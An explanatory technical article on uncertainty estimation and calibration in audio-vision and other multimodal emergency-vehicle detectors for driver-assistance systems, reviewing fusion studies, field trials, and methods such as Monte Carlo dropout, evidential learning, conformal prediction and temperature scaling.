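# Uncertainty estimates in audio-vision and other multimodal detectors for driver-assistance systems: robustness, interpretability and assurance

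## What do driver-assistance detectors do, and what does sound add to cameras?

A driver-assistance system (ADAS) is a vehicle function that warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible for driving. Common examples are forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Each depends on a detector, a trained model that reports whether something, such as a pedestrian or a siren, is present and sometimes where. Detectors in cars on sale mostly use cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Researchers have also built detectors that use microphones, chiefly to find emergency vehicles, and some of these also estimate the uncertainty of each output. Such an estimate might help a car switch to its better sensor, or help an engineer predict where the detector will fail. Its usefulness depends on what the detector's output triggers and on who is driving.

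### The driver's role

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels by the roles of the human and the system. At Level 0 there is no sustained automation. At Level 1 the car continuously controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving, but at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. Level 4 removes that duty within a limited service area, and Level 5 removes it everywhere.

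People misread Level 2 more often than any other level. A Level 2 car can hold its lane and its distance for long stretches, but *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the driver as "fully responsible" at Level 2, as at Levels 0 and 1. SAE International defines the driver's role by the design of the system, not by what the person does. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. Buyers cannot avoid this responsibility, because no car that consumers can buy today offers Level 3 or above, according to NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*.

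SAE International leaves warnings and emergency braking out of the levels because they act only briefly, whereas NHTSA's chart puts them under Level 0. The difference has no practical effect here, since the driver's role is the same under both schemes.

A sensor measures the scene, the detector turns the measurement into an output ("vehicle ahead, closing fast"), and a decision rule compares that output with a threshold. Forward collision warning sounds or displays an alert but leaves any braking to the driver. NHTSA describes two forms of automatic emergency braking. One adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and the other applies the brakes when the driver does not brake at all.

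The same detector can trigger both alerts and braking, but its errors have different consequences in each case. A false alert briefly distracts the driver and, if it happens often, reduces their trust in the system. If a false alarm triggers the brakes, the car slows for no reason, possibly with another car close behind. A detector may therefore be good enough to advise a driver but far from good enough to control the car. The in-car siren systems described below only advise the driver.

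### Turning sound into a picture

A modality is one kind of sensor input, such as sound, camera images, radar or lidar (laser ranging). A neural network receives a camera image as a grid of numbers, a format it handles well. A microphone produces a sequence of pressure readings, from which the pitch of a siren is hard to extract. Engineers therefore convert the recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.

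John and Dabaja (2026), in *AVNet*, set out the conversion for a detector of emergency vehicles that takes both sound and video. They start from 22,050 readings per second and cut the recording into overlapping windows of 1,024 readings, or about 46 milliseconds. A Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency within each window. A bank of 128 filters then pools neighbouring frequencies on the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch:

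m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. On this scale 100 Hz and 200 Hz lie about 133 units apart, while 5,000 Hz and 5,100 Hz lie only about 20 apart, so the grid keeps fine detail among low notes and blurs it among high ones. The last step takes the logarithm of the energy. A siren that is fainter by some factor, because it is further away, then has all its values shifted by the same amount, and its pattern survives.

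For a ten-second clip, the result is a grid of 128 frequency bands by 430 time steps. Sirens are easy to recognise in such a grid. In *An advanced multimodal driver-assistance prototype for emergency-vehicle detection*, Gabrielli, Migliorelli and colleagues (2024) set out to detect the Italian ambulance siren. This siren switches between tones at 392 Hz and 660 Hz, so it appears as two alternating bars. A network designed for photographs can learn that pattern with little modification.

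### What microphones pick up, and what they miss

Cameras, radar and lidar need a clear line of sight. Sound bends around corners and bounces off walls, so a microphone can pick up a vehicle that the car's other sensors cannot detect.

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured how much warning sound can give of a vehicle hidden behind a corner. They used 56 microphones on the roof of a car to record at blind T-junctions, with a vehicle approaching from behind the corner in 42 recordings and no vehicle approaching in 41. Their method detected engine and tyre noise, without sirens, and gave a warning in 88% of the hidden approaches, on average 1.7 seconds before the vehicle came into view. At 30 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in that time. A camera can't give any warning while the vehicle is out of view. The method also produced 107 false alarms per hour, but this figure is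 rough because it comes from only about six minutes of hazard-free sound. Xu and Sankar present the output as a driver advisory and explicitly not as a control command.

Those results apply to a stationary car. With the microphones on a moving car, the same decision rule detected only 29% of approaches. An older, more permissive rule still detected 97%, but with around 1,660 false alarms per hour, which no driver would tolerate. The car's own noise was a bigger obstacle than the corner.

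Banchero, Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization*, found in road recordings that wind over an exposed microphone masks the frequencies that matter for detecting sirens. They suspended the microphone in foam inside a cone-shaped housing, which cut noise by more than 25 decibels at high frequencies but by much less at low ones. They handle the remaining noise in software.

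Moving the microphone into the cabin avoids the wind, but soundproofing muffles outside sounds, and conversation and the radio add noise. Castorena, Banchero and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interior vs. Exterior Vehicle Microphone Placement*, recorded sirens inside and outside a parked car at the same time. In both sessions, their transformer-based detector had far higher recall, the share of real events it finds, with the outside microphones. With a quiet cabin, recall was 0.76 outside and 0.38 inside. In a second session, with people talking and the radio playing, it was 0.54 outside and 0.18 inside. Cabin noise can hardly explain the whole drop outside the car, so the second session was probably harder in other ways too.

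Microphone housing and placement cannot help when there is no sound to detect. Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) note in *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* that emergency vehicles sometimes run with lights but no siren, particularly at night. Their camera-only detector for flashing blue lights found 94.1% of the lights in its test images and worked at up to 70 metres in field tests. Bicycles and electric cars are similarly hard to detect by sound because they make so little noise.

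Cameras tend to fail because of darkness, glare or obstruction, while microphones tend to fail because of wind, road noise or silence. This difference is the reason for combining them, but some conditions can impair both at once. Xu and Sankar note that heavy rain can soil a lens and raise the noise level at the same time.

### Two ways to combine them

Fusion means combining modalities to make one decision. Early fusion joins their features, the intermediate numbers that a network extracts from each input, and one model makes a decision from the combined features. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and then merges the predictions. Early fusion can use finer relations between images and sound, such as a siren growing louder as a vehicle grows larger in the frame. Late fusion is easier to inspect because an engineer can see which prediction came from which sensor.

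AVNet uses early fusion (some authors would call it intermediate, because each input passes through its own network before the two are combined). It takes one video frame per second, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, together with the spectrogram. For each second, the network computes a weighted blend of 80 small patches of that second's spectrogram, using the frame's features to set the weights. Further layers take ten of these blends, one per second, and output probabilities for four classes: ambulance, fire engine, police car and ordinary road. If a sensor drops out, the model substitutes a learned placeholder for the missing input. John and Dabaja first trained two specialist networks, one on sound and one on video, then trained the combined model partly to reproduce the specialists' probabilities.

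The training set held about 2,528 ten-second YouTube clips and the test set 281. Overall accuracy was 56.2% from audio, 51.6% from video and 66.6% from both, where guessing would score 25%. The gain was far from even:

| Class | Test clips | Audio | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 61 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Fire engine | 70 | 65.7% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Police car | 74 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 78.4% |
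| Ordinary road | 76 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 65.8% |

Fusion helped most with ambulances. In small, blurry frames they look like any white van, and their sirens overlap in pitch with those of fire engines, so neither video nor sound is enough alone. For fire engines, fusion did worse than sound by itself. John and Dabaja suggest that a fire engine's siren is distinctive enough on its own and that poor video then makes the combined model less accurate. That is plausible, but the drop was six clips out of 70, which could be due to chance. The gain for ambulances, 18 clips out of 61, is less likely to be.

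The test has several features that limit what it shows about cars. The clips come from YouTube, not vehicle sensors. John and Dabaja kept the version of the model that scored highest on the test clips, which inflates the result. They report figures only for runs with both inputs present, so it remains unknown how useful the placeholder is when a microphone or camera fails. The 65.8% accuracy on ordinary road deserves more attention than the headline figure. Because the other three classes are all emergency vehicles, about a third of the clips without an emergency vehicle were labelled as having one, an error rate that would cause a great many false alarms in a car.

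AVNet also attaches a probability to every output, but nobody knows how reliable those probabilities are. John and Dabaja do not report calibration, which is whether outputs given 80% confidence, for example, are correct about 80% of the time. They used a training technique reputed to improve calibration but did not measure whether it had.

### When both sensors must agree

The simplest late fusion rule is an AND gate, where the system acts only if the camera and microphone both report an emergency vehicle. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 10% of empty scenes and misses 10% of real vehicles, and that their errors are independent. With the AND rule, false alarms fall to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) while misses rise to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With an OR rule, where a report from either sensor is enough, false alarms rise to 19% and misses fall to 1%, so the choice between the rules depends on which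 error is worse.

*False Positive Reduction in Emergency Vehicle Detection Using a Multimodal Edge-Based System* (Kristiawan, Galinium and colleagues, 2026) describes an 11-day trial of the AND rule in July 2025, at a junction near a hospital in Magelang, Indonesia. The system was meant to turn traffic lights green for ambulances. A camera on a pole searched for emergency vehicles. A small microphone unit recorded sound only when the camera found a candidate, then checked the 640-millisecond recording for a siren. The light changed only if the siren probability reached 0.80.

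Of 1,380 detection events, 70 were real emergencies, according to a review of the recordings. The camera alone produced 900 false positives, mostly from sources such as white vans and headlight glare, and only about 6% of its alarms were correct. Requiring confirmation from the microphone eliminated the false positives. The combined system detected 61 of the 70 emergencies (87.1% recall), as many as the camera alone. Kristiawan and colleagues attribute six of the nine misses to vehicles blocking the camera's view and three to street noise.

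The published counts are not fully consistent. The 900 false positives and a further 421 detections of emergency vehicles without a siren account for all 1,321 of the camera's detections, so the 61 successes are not included in that total. And if noise at the microphone caused three of the misses, the camera alone should have done slightly better than the camera and microphone together. The drop in false positives is too large to be explained by counting errors. The recall figure is less certain, since with only 70 emergencies the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 77% to 93%.

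Those 421 vehicles matter more for driver assistance. Kristiawan and colleagues defined an emergency as a visible vehicle with an audible siren, so ignoring a silent ambulance counted as correct. This makes sense for a traffic light near a hospital, because many of those ambulances were presumably in no hurry. But a driver approaching a junction may well need to know about an ambulance with its lights on and its siren off, and the same rule would suppress that alert every time. The trial is good evidence that requiring sensors to agree removes false alarms at a fixed roadside post, but it provides little evidence about a moving car, where wind and tyre noise would also interfere with the microphone.

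### Microphones in cars

Gabrielli and colleagues built a prototype that was closer to a product. They fitted a Mercedes A-Class with eight microphones: four in the cabin, two in the boot and two behind the number plate, where sound from the rear is least obstructed. The system analyses sound continuously to detect sirens. When it detects one, it uses a driver-facing camera to check whether the driver's eyes are open and whether their gaze has moved to a mirror. If the driver seems unaware, the system shows a warning on a head-up display and plays an audible cue. The camera does not film the ambulance, so the prototype uses both sound and vision but does not fuse evidence about the same object.

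One argument for such an alert is that modern cabins are quiet. Gabrielli and colleagues cite a test car whose body cut outside sound by 45 decibels and made a siren audible more than five seconds later. They also calculate that an ambulance 50 metres behind and 20 km/h faster catches up in about nine seconds. Since the driver needs several of those seconds to make way, they allowed the system less than one.

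For siren detection, they report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect and precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. The gaze check was right 97% of the time. They describe the work as an initial experimental stage, and the detector covers only Italian ambulance sirens. Banchero and colleagues report still better figures, 100% recall and 92% precision, for a system with four outside microphones that shows the driver a siren's direction and rough distance. But they tested it using a megaphone as the siren, with the microphones on a car standing in a car park, so the test left out the road noise that proved so damaging in Xu and Sankar's recordings.

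Gabrielli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no car on sale had emergency-vehicle detection as standard equipment. Companies have shown interest, and Banchero and colleagues discuss patents from Magna, a parts supplier, and Zoox, a driverless-car developer, but a patent shows only that a company thought an idea worth protecting. Suitable training data is also scarce. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) observe in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* that the large datasets used to train driving systems rarely include sound, so sirens from hidden vehicles are mostly absent from them. The evidence on audio-vision detection in cars therefore comes almost entirely from prototypes and recordings.

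### Emergency scenes and the US regulator

Regulators have started to judge driverless cars by how they handle emergency vehicles. In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of these cars, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", a term for a hazard caused by the limits of a function that is working as designed, not by a broken part. NHTSA also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It named no companies or incidents, but Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions local coverage of a Waymo car in Dallas that partly blocked fire engines on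 their way to a burning apartment building.

The letter concerns driverless cars and does not change the role of the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car, who must still notice the ambulance and make way. A camera could pick up every cue the letter lists, so it does not require microphones. The letter is relevant to driver assistance by analogy, because a detector that does exactly what its designers intended can still be unsafe if they did not allow for situations that any driver will meet.

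Adding sound can help in such situations, but the fire engines in AVNet and the silent ambulances in Magelang show that a second sensor can also mislead the system or block a detection by the first. Uncertainty estimates are meant to let a system tell which sensor is reliable at a given moment. In a 2023 audio-vision study built around voice commands, Guan and others claimed that these estimates improve robustness and interpretability. Robustness means that performance holds up when a sensor fails, the weather turns bad or conditions differ from those in training. Interpretability means that a person can understand why the detector gave an output and when it is likely to be wrong.

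## How is a detector's uncertainty computed, and when is it calibrated?

Whether an uncertainty estimate can make a detector more robust or easier to understand depends on what the estimate measures. Engineers can compute one with several methods, which measure different things and require very different amounts of computation. Whether the estimates are calibrated is a separate question.

### Noisy input and missing knowledge

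Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input. If wind drowns out most of a siren, the remaining sound may fit a siren and a reversing alarm equally well, and further training would not show which it was. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. An American siren could reach the microphones of Gabrielli and colleagues' prototype clearly, but a detector built only for Italian sirens would still have no good basis for its output. Training on recordings of American sirens would remove that uncertainty.

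Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in terms of probabilities in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* A model estimates how probable each outcome is for a given input. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if the estimate were exactly right, and epistemic uncertainty is the lack of knowledge about how close the estimate is to the true probability. A single probability cannot express both, because a siren probability of 50% may come from an ambiguous recording or from a sound unlike anything in the training set.

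Both the class and the position that a detector assigns to an object can be uncertain. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, calls the first semantic uncertainty and the second spatial uncertainty. Automatic braking depends on both, because a pedestrian in the lane calls for a different response from one on the pavement.

### Why raw confidence tends to run high

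A classification network ends in one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With two classes, only the difference z between the logits matters, and the formula reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 3 gives a probability of 95%.

Training causes part of the overconfidence. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, and it keeps falling as the network grows more confident in an answer that is already correct. Raising the logit difference from 3 to 6 cuts the loss on a correctly classified example from 0.049 to 0.0025. A large network can fit nearly all of its training examples, so training keeps widening these differences, and confidence on new examples rises more than accuracy does. *Multivariate Confidence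 Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research which found that modern classifiers tend to be overconfident, and reports miscalibration in object detectors too.

Softmax also cannot show that an input is unfamiliar, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the training classes. If AVNet received the sound of a train horn, its four class probabilities would still add up to 1, and one of them could easily be high. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) point out in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* that a softmax output can be very confident whether the network has strong evidence or almost none.

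### Comparing several outputs

One remedy is to produce several outputs for the same input and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout does this with a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, and record the average and spread of the probabilities.

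The spread makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Entropy, written H, measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. For two classes it runs from 0 bits at complete certainty to 1 bit at 50/50. The usual split is:

epistemic part = H(average of the outputs) − average of H(each output)

The last term is the aleatoric part. If all 20 passes give a siren probability of 50%, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric because every pass gives the same ambiguous result. If ten passes give 99% and ten give 1%, the average is again 50% and the total 1 bit. But each pass alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from differences between passes. Jürgens and colleagues mention that some researchers doubt whether the two kinds of uncertainty add up in this way.

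Running time is the main practical objection to sampling. At 30 frames per second, a detector has 33 milliseconds per frame, so each of 20 full passes would have to take less than two milliseconds. Engineers can save time by confining dropout to the last layers, so that the rest of the network runs only once. Each pass also produces its own boxes, and the software must work out which ones belong to the same object. In *EvCenterNet*, Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) describe an early sampling method that clustered the boxes afterwards, and consider such methods too slow to be very useful for automated driving.

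Monte Carlo dropout also makes a questionable statistical assumption, that copies of one network with random units switched off represent the range of networks the training data would support. The spread of the copies' predictions depends partly on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. Küppers and colleagues cite findings that such uncertainty estimates are biased and need calibration.

A deep ensemble replaces the thinned copies with separate networks, typically trained on the same data from different random starting points. Five networks need about five times the training, memory and computing time. The method assumes that the networks will agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) states this as an assumption, and it can fail. Five networks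 trained only on Italian sirens may all classify an American one as ordinary traffic, and the estimated uncertainty would then be low even though the classification is wrong.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, and approximations can reduce accuracy as well as add computing time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise the next bend from a driverless racing car's camera, using 735 images. With seven types of bend, an ordinary network was right 67.9% of the time and a Bayesian one only 56.5%. When they merged the seven types into three, the Bayesian network was slightly more accurate, at 82.6% against 81.1%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems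 to depend on how much data there is for the distinctions the network has to learn.

Shen and colleagues favour a compromise called distillation. Engineers train several networks, then train one more to reproduce the spread of their outputs. The car runs only the last network, so the extra computation takes place in the laboratory rather than on the vehicle's computer.

### Evidential outputs

Evidential deep learning aims to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network in a single pass. In place of a probability for each class, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence, e_k. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is:

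α_k = e_k + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

Here p_k is the predicted probability and u, often called vacuity, is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, siren and no siren, the formulas separate cases that softmax would merge:

| Evidence for a siren | Evidence against | Siren probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
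| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The second row describes an ambiguous sound of a familiar type, and the third an unfamiliar sound. The training loss has two terms. The first falls as evidence for the correct class grows, and the second pulls the output towards zero evidence, with a weight λ that the engineer sets. The method adds little computation at run time, which explains much of its appeal for cars.

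Nallapareddy and colleagues adapted the method to a driving detector that searches each image for the centres of objects. They had to change the loss function because very few pixels in a street scene are object centres, and the original gave those few too little weight. Their detector was more precise than the model they started from and only slightly slower.

Several theoretical papers question whether vacuity measures what the model has not learned. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the proposed losses do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, because each training recording comes with a single label, such as "siren", and not with a true probability or a true spread of probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*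 (2023), by the same three researchers, extends the argument, concluding that no loss of this type seems able to reward faithful reporting of epistemic uncertainty and that the task requires a prior, an assumption made before any data arrive.

Shen and colleagues worked out that, for a wide class of evidential losses, the ideal network's total evidence on familiar inputs is 1/λ, regardless of the training set's size. With two classes and λ = 0.01, total evidence is 100, so S is 102 and vacuity is about 0.02. Real epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data increase. When the researchers trained evidential image classifiers on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose but the supposed epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

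Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who defend the method in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that vacuity does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They argue that it has a sound Bayesian meaning as "distributional" uncertainty, the spread in the class probabilities for one input given a fixed network. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the method to search results and treats the method as a heuristic that can give a useful proxy.

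A proxy may be enough for some purposes. Shen and colleagues found that evidential networks work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and Jürgens and colleagues note that such tasks need only relative values. An engineer could reasonably use a vacuity of 0.6 as a sign that a sound is less familiar than one with a vacuity of 0.1, even though 0.6 has no meaning by itself.

Even the relative values of evidential uncertainty may add little. Golovchits and colleagues tested evidential outputs on drone detection with a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver, a combination close to audio-vision. Classification accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than with a retrained conventional model. In the main tests, however, vacuity was no better at identifying errors than the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which can be computed from any softmax network's output.

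### Error margins for boxes

The methods so far mostly concern what an object is. For its position, a detector can output a variance, σ², alongside each coordinate μ of the box it draws. If the true coordinate is y, the usual training loss is:

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger variance reduces the first term of the loss and raises the second. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error the network typically makes on inputs of that kind, so the network learns to predict a larger variance for distant or half-hidden objects. This adds a few outputs to the network and takes hardly any extra time.

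The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve. If they do, about 95% of true coordinates lie within two standard deviations of μ. The formula also captures only the noise in the training data, so on an unfamiliar type of vehicle, the predicted variance can be as wrong as the box. Küppers found that common detectors are miscalibrated in both position and class confidence, and that correcting both clearly improved object tracking from frame to frame.

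Ensembles also have trouble estimating uncertainty about an object's position. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a comparison by Timans and others on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The margins were meant to contain the true bounding box 90% of the time. Those from a deep ensemble did so 21% of the time, compared with 88% for conformal prediction.

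### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction can be applied to any detector and replaces its single answer with a set of answers. The engineer sets aside n labelled cases that were not used in training and scores how badly the detector did on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct class. To allow an error rate α, the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new clip, the output is the set of all classes whose scores do not exceed the cut-off. AVNet might give {ambulance} for a clear clip and {ambulance, fire engine} for a blurry one.

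If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, then:

P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. A new case's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. This result does not depend on the detector being good or on the data following a particular distribution. At run time, the method adds only a comparison with the stored cut-off.

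The probability is an average over cases and over the random choice of calibration cases, so it does not apply to any one output or condition. If a tenth of driving takes place at night, sets that are right 94% of the time by day and 54% at night still meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also covers sets of all sizes together, so a set that contains only "ambulance" may not have a 90% chance of being right. A poor detector can meet the guarantee by producing sets too large to be useful to a driver.

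Exchangeability is the harder requirement to meet in driving. Successive video frames resemble each other, and rain lasts for minutes, so the frames from a drive are not a random sample from the calibration data. Taylor and colleagues found that a detector using a threshold calibrated on clear days missed more objects at night than the set limit allowed.

Their study used a related method, conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of a wrong set. The loss here was the fraction of objects in an image that the detector missed. The engineer picks the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfies:

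n/(n + 1) × (average loss at τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a limit α of 20%, the average loss on those images must be no more than about 19.2%. The margin makes up for the limited number of images. The expected loss on a new image is then at most α if the images are exchangeable, the loss has an upper bound (here 1) and never rises as the threshold falls, and the lowest threshold meets the limit.

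This guarantee limits misses, which many conformal methods for detectors do not do because they cover only the objects the detector has found. But it does not limit false alarms. To keep misses within 20%, Taylor and colleagues had to accept between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the dataset and conditions.

### Measuring calibration

All these methods except conformal prediction produce a confidence that may or may not match how often the detector is right. A detector is calibrated if, for every value p, outputs with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the outputs into groups, or bins, by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

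ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N the total number. Suppose a detector makes 80 detections with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 72 are correct, and 20 with a mean confidence of 0.60, of which 10 are correct. Accuracy is 0.90 in the first bin and 0.50 in the second, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

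ECE's weighting can hide errors in the outputs that matter most. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) repeats an earlier argument that ECE gives more weight to bins with many examples and is therefore less informative for safety-critical work. In the example, the less confident detections have twice the gap between confidence and accuracy but contribute only a third of the ECE. Opposite errors within a bin can also cancel, for instance if a detector is overconfident in rain and underconfident in sunshine. Using more bins shows finer detail, but each bin then holds fewer outputs, so its accuracy is less certain.

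### Calibration for detectors

ECE suits a model that gives one answer per clip. An object detector can draw any number of boxes, and an object it misses has no box and therefore no confidence score. Küppers and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with precision, the share of reported detections that are correct. Under this definition, 90 out of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 should match a real object. A match requires the right class and enough overlap between the predicted and true boxes, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

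The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), in its original form, groups detections by confidence and by the position and size of the box. Küppers and colleagues included position and size because they found that miscalibration in one detector grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears. Later studies often group by confidence alone, and so lose information about how calibration varies with position and size.

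D-ECE depends heavily on how much overlap a detection needs to count as correct. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, D-ECE was 19.2% when the required overlap was 0.6 and 32.5% when it was 0.75, even though the detector and its confidences were the same.

D-ECE also depends on the confidence threshold above which detections are counted. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors. One had the worst D-ECE at the customary threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. A published D-ECE is therefore of little use to a carmaker unless it was calculated at the threshold at which the car will act.

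The most serious gap in the usual evaluation is that it ignores missed objects, one of the structural drawbacks listed in *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026). After calibration, one of the most accurate detectors in Kuzucu and colleagues' study found 77.3% of objects at its operating threshold, and the other 22.7% had no effect on D-ECE. For the same reason, a detector gives no direct estimate of the chance that a stretch of road is clear. When *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used detectors' confidences to approximate that chance, the ECE for large test regions was 0.99, almost the worst possible value.

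### Temperature and Platt scaling

An engineer can often correct miscalibration without retraining the detector. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by one number, T, before converting it to a probability. The engineer chooses the T that best fits a separate set of labelled data. A detection with a logit of 3 has a confidence of 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2.

Because every logit shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of detections does not change, and an adjusted threshold selects the same detections as before scaling. For example, a threshold of 90% at T = 1 selects the same detections as a threshold of 75% at T = 2. Temperature scaling therefore cannot help a detector find a pedestrian it had ranked below a shadow. It matters when later software uses the confidence scores themselves, for example to weigh a camera's confidence against a microphone's.

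Platt scaling fits a shift as well as a scale:

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling when a = 1/T and b = 0. The shift b is important for detectors because without it, a logit of 0 gives 50% at any temperature. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct detections that have a raw confidence of 50% but are right only 30% of the time. Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling preserves the ranking of detections as long as a is positive.

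Kuzucu and colleagues used one of these simple corrections, Platt scaling, to cut a detector's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8% to 0.9%, while its standard accuracy score stayed at 44.1. Another detector, trained specifically for good calibration, had a D-ECE of 8.7%.

But a correction for one definition of calibration can make another worse. The same Platt scaling raised an error measure that also accounts for how well the boxes fit, from 13.2% to 16.3%. In the empty-space study, Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size, but the benefit disappeared for regions of other sizes. The result also depends on the data used for fitting. Another correction in Kuzucu and colleagues' tests lowered the D-ECE to 1.3% when fitted to COCO images, but when fitted to a different collection it gave 14.2%, which was worse than no correction.

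### A calibrated detector can be useless

Suppose 1% of one-second audio windows contain a siren. A detector that outputs a siren probability of 1% for every window is perfectly calibrated, because its output matches how often sirens occur. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its output can't help a driver distinguish windows with a siren from those without one.

Compare it with a second detector over 10,000 windows, 100 of which contain a siren. The second detector outputs 80% for 100 windows, of which 80 contain a siren, and about 0.2% for the other 9,900, which contain the remaining 20. It is also perfectly calibrated. If the car alerts the driver whenever the output exceeds 50%, the two perform as follows:

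| | Always 1% | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Sirens found | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0036 |
| Log loss | 0.056 | 0.019 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there was a siren and 0 if not. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. For both, lower is better, and both are proper scores, meaning that the true probability gets the best expected result. If the true probability is q and the detector outputs p, the expected Brier score is:

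q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is smallest when p equals q. The second term depends on how predictable the event is from what the detector has picked up. The second detector does better on this term because it separates windows with a siren from windows without one, which makes the event much more predictable within each group.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. An output of 99.9% that turns out wrong adds almost 1 to the Brier total and 6.9 to the log-loss total. The log-loss penalty grows without limit as the confidence of a wrong output approaches 100%. Log loss is therefore better at exposing a detector that is rarely but disastrously overconfident. Either score can look excellent when the event is rare. For example, a constant output can achieve a Brier score of 0.0099, so a published score needs to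 be reported with the score of a constant output for comparison.

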